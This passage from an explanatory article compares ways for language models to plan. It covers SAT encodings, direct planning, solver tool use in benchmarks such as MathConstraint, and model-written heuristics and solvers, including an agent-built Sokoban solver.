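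Even with longer reasoning, language models do worse as formulas grow. In the matched-pair test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 classified both formulas of a pair correctly in 79% of cases with 25 variables and in 35% with 50. The second figure overstates its performance, since only about a fifth of the runs at that size finished. On random formulas with 75 variables, most models kept answering "satisfiable" even when the formulas had so many clauses that almost none were satisfiable. SAT solvers, by comparison, can handle planning formulas with more than 200,000 variables.

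Planning problems often have shortcuts that random formulas lack, which may explain why Gemini succeeded at planning despite these results. In the blocks world, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which needs no search. Planning should therefore be much harder for a model when tight limits rule out such strategies, although the benchmark by Corrêa and colleagues didn't test this separately.

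A SAT solver's difficulty with a formula is also a poor guide to whether a language model will succeed on it. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with similar sizes and numbers of clauses. The solver Glucose had up to 51 times as many conflicts on one kind as on the other. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did 20 and 17 percentage points better on the kind that is easy for Glucose, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. In another test, Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses of formulas that Llama 3.3 had always classified correctly. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%, although the logical problem was the same.

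### Recognising that no plan exists

The bias towards "satisfiable" matters for planning because an agent with the same bias will attempt impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a finding that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable blocks-world problems. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 and other models detected contradictions between stated constraints much more often than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly when the researchers removed a tool the task needed.

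To show that no plan exists, a planner has to reason about everything the agent could ever reach. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible or what it changes, but helped little with questions about which facts or actions the agent can ever reach.

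Training can improve a model's verdicts on whether a problem is solvable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems after reinforcement learning for this task. The model's verdicts can still be wrong, whereas a SAT solver can prove that no plan exists within a given horizon.

### Giving the model a solver

Models can call a solver as needed to supplement their own reasoning. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 puzzles, such as colouring the points of a network or placing queens on a chessboard. Each model had to give a solution or state that none exists. It attempted the puzzles once without tools and once with up to eight rounds of Python, including SAT and SMT solvers. The table shows the results for seven models, with their ranks among all 12.

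| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% (1st) | 80.9% (1st) |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% (2nd) | 66.6% (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% (3rd) | 72.9% (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% (5th) | 77.5% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% (joint 6th) | 41.3% (9th) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% (joint 6th) | 36.5% (joint 10th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% (11th) | 70.5% (4th) |

Sonnet gained the most, probably because it ran without extended reasoning and so had to answer quickly when it had no tools. It correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72% of the puzzles, but rarely produced a solution that passed the check. Sonnet scored 18.5%, while a program that always answered "no solution" would have scored 30.7%.

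Tools raised scores by an average of 28 percentage points for the six proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but by only about 11 for the other six. The models have to write a correct encoding within a few attempts, and when Pati and colleagues counted only the first four rounds, some models' scores fell by up to 37 points. On an easier set of puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower with tools (71.8%) than without (82.7%).

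The experiment doesn't isolate the value of SAT, since the models could also write an ordinary search program in Python. It also used only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed, which left more room for tools to help. The puzzles don't involve actions with preconditions and effects, so they don't test whether models can encode planning problems.

### Writing a solver once

Direct planning starts from scratch with every problem. In a position paper, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that this wastes work and gives no guarantees. They propose using the language model once for each kind of problem, to write something that ordinary programs can test and then run many times without it. It could write any of these:

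- parts of a search program, such as the code that lists the possible next states or estimates the distance to the goal
- a PDDL description for an existing planner
- a policy, which is a program that chooses the next action directly.

Katz and colleagues think policies suit agents best, because a policy can contain loops and look things up between actions. PDDL is poorly suited to requests such as "pay all my friends", because the planner doesn't know in advance how many friends there are. In all three approaches, someone still has to decide which facts about the world the program should track, and current language models are poor at this.

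In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) show how testing can improve such a program. For each of ten domains, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a heuristic, which is a function that estimates the distance to the goal. They wanted each heuristic to be good enough that the planner never has to search. For this to work, every state the planner reaches must have an action that leads to a lower estimate, so the planner can just keep taking such actions.

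Suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. Gemini's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. When the robot picks up either block, that block's destination is still covered, and the heuristic added a penalty for this that raised the estimate to 5, so every possible move seemed to lead away from the goal. A checking program returned this kind of failure to Gemini as a counterexample. The final heuristic accounts for the two blocks being in each other's way at the start and gives 6, so picking one up lowers the estimate to 5.

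Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain. Without search, the planner solved 623 of 900 new and mostly much larger problems. The best earlier method for generating heuristics with a language model solved 573, even with search. In 2,700 runs on the new problems, the planner reached a state with no improving action only once, and all its other failures were timeouts. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the heuristics generalise, because Pereira and colleagues checked the property only on small training problems.

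Agents can also build an entire solver. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026), a software developer describes having Claude models write one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto goals. Healey wrote none of the code. One session with Claude Opus 5.5 ran for 14 days and used about 430 subagents. The model calls would have cost about $3,500 at normal prices, and the experiments and benchmark runs took 15,000 processor-core hours.

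The resulting solver, Soksolv, solves more levels than any other published solver in both standard collections, including 24 that no program had solved before. With ten minutes per level, it solved 10 more levels than Festival, the leading rival, in the collection of 3,272 levels and 18 more in the collection of 10,043. The margins are small because both programs solve nearly every level, but Soksolv was also about three times as fast on the levels that other solvers can solve.

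A program that the agents could not edit replayed every solution move by move, so any solution Soksolv returns is certain to be valid. Healey also tested each new rule for discarding hopeless positions on 2,632 known solutions, and found two rules that would have discarded solvable positions. A rule can pass this test and still be wrong about some other level, so a level may have a solution even if Soksolv finds none.

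Sokoban suited this method unusually well because its rules are exact and there are thousands of levels to practise on. The model calls cost an average of about 36 cents for each of the 9,756 different levels in the two collections, and solving further levels requires no model calls.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what someone has to provide first.

| | Description and SAT solver | Direct planning | Model-written solver |
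|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plan valid? | Yes, for the description | Only a separate check can tell | Yes, if a trusted program applies or checks the actions |
| Can it guarantee the fewest steps? | Yes | No | Only with a suitable search method |
| Cost per task | Usually low once the description exists | A full model run every time | Low after a large initial cost |
| Can it prove that no plan exists? | Up to the horizon, or further with a bound or an invariant | No | Only if the search is exhaustive and discards no valid plan |
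| Formal description | Necessary | Necessary only for checking | Exact rules or a simulator |

The case for a SAT solver is strongest when limits are tight, when the user needs a shortest plan, or when a wrong action would have serious consequences. A solver can also be better for large problems. In the scheduling tasks, direct planning fell far behind CP-SAT as the number of steps grew. These advantages depend on a correct description of the problem, and language models still make mistakes when writing one.

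Direct planning makes most sense for a single task with loose constraints, such as organising a team lunch, where describing every possible action would take longer than finding a plan. It also avoids errors in formalisation. However, the model can still misinterpret the request, and without a formal description there is less for a person or program to inspect. If a validator is available, the model can try again until a plan passes, as Haiku did. A plan that passes is valid, but the model may never find one.

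A model-written solver is worthwhile when the same kind of problem recurs, such as routing deliveries every morning. It can use knowledge about the domain that a general SAT encoding lacks. If the model writes only a heuristic and the planner searches exhaustively, mistakes in the heuristic can slow the search but can't make it miss a plan, given enough time and memory.

A system could also choose a method for each problem, but this would require information about how its own language model performs. Debnath and colleagues found that a standard planning heuristic predicts the length of the shortest plan very well without solving the problem. The predicted length was not enough to decide whether to give a problem to the model or a planner, because the model's success also depended on the names used in the problem.
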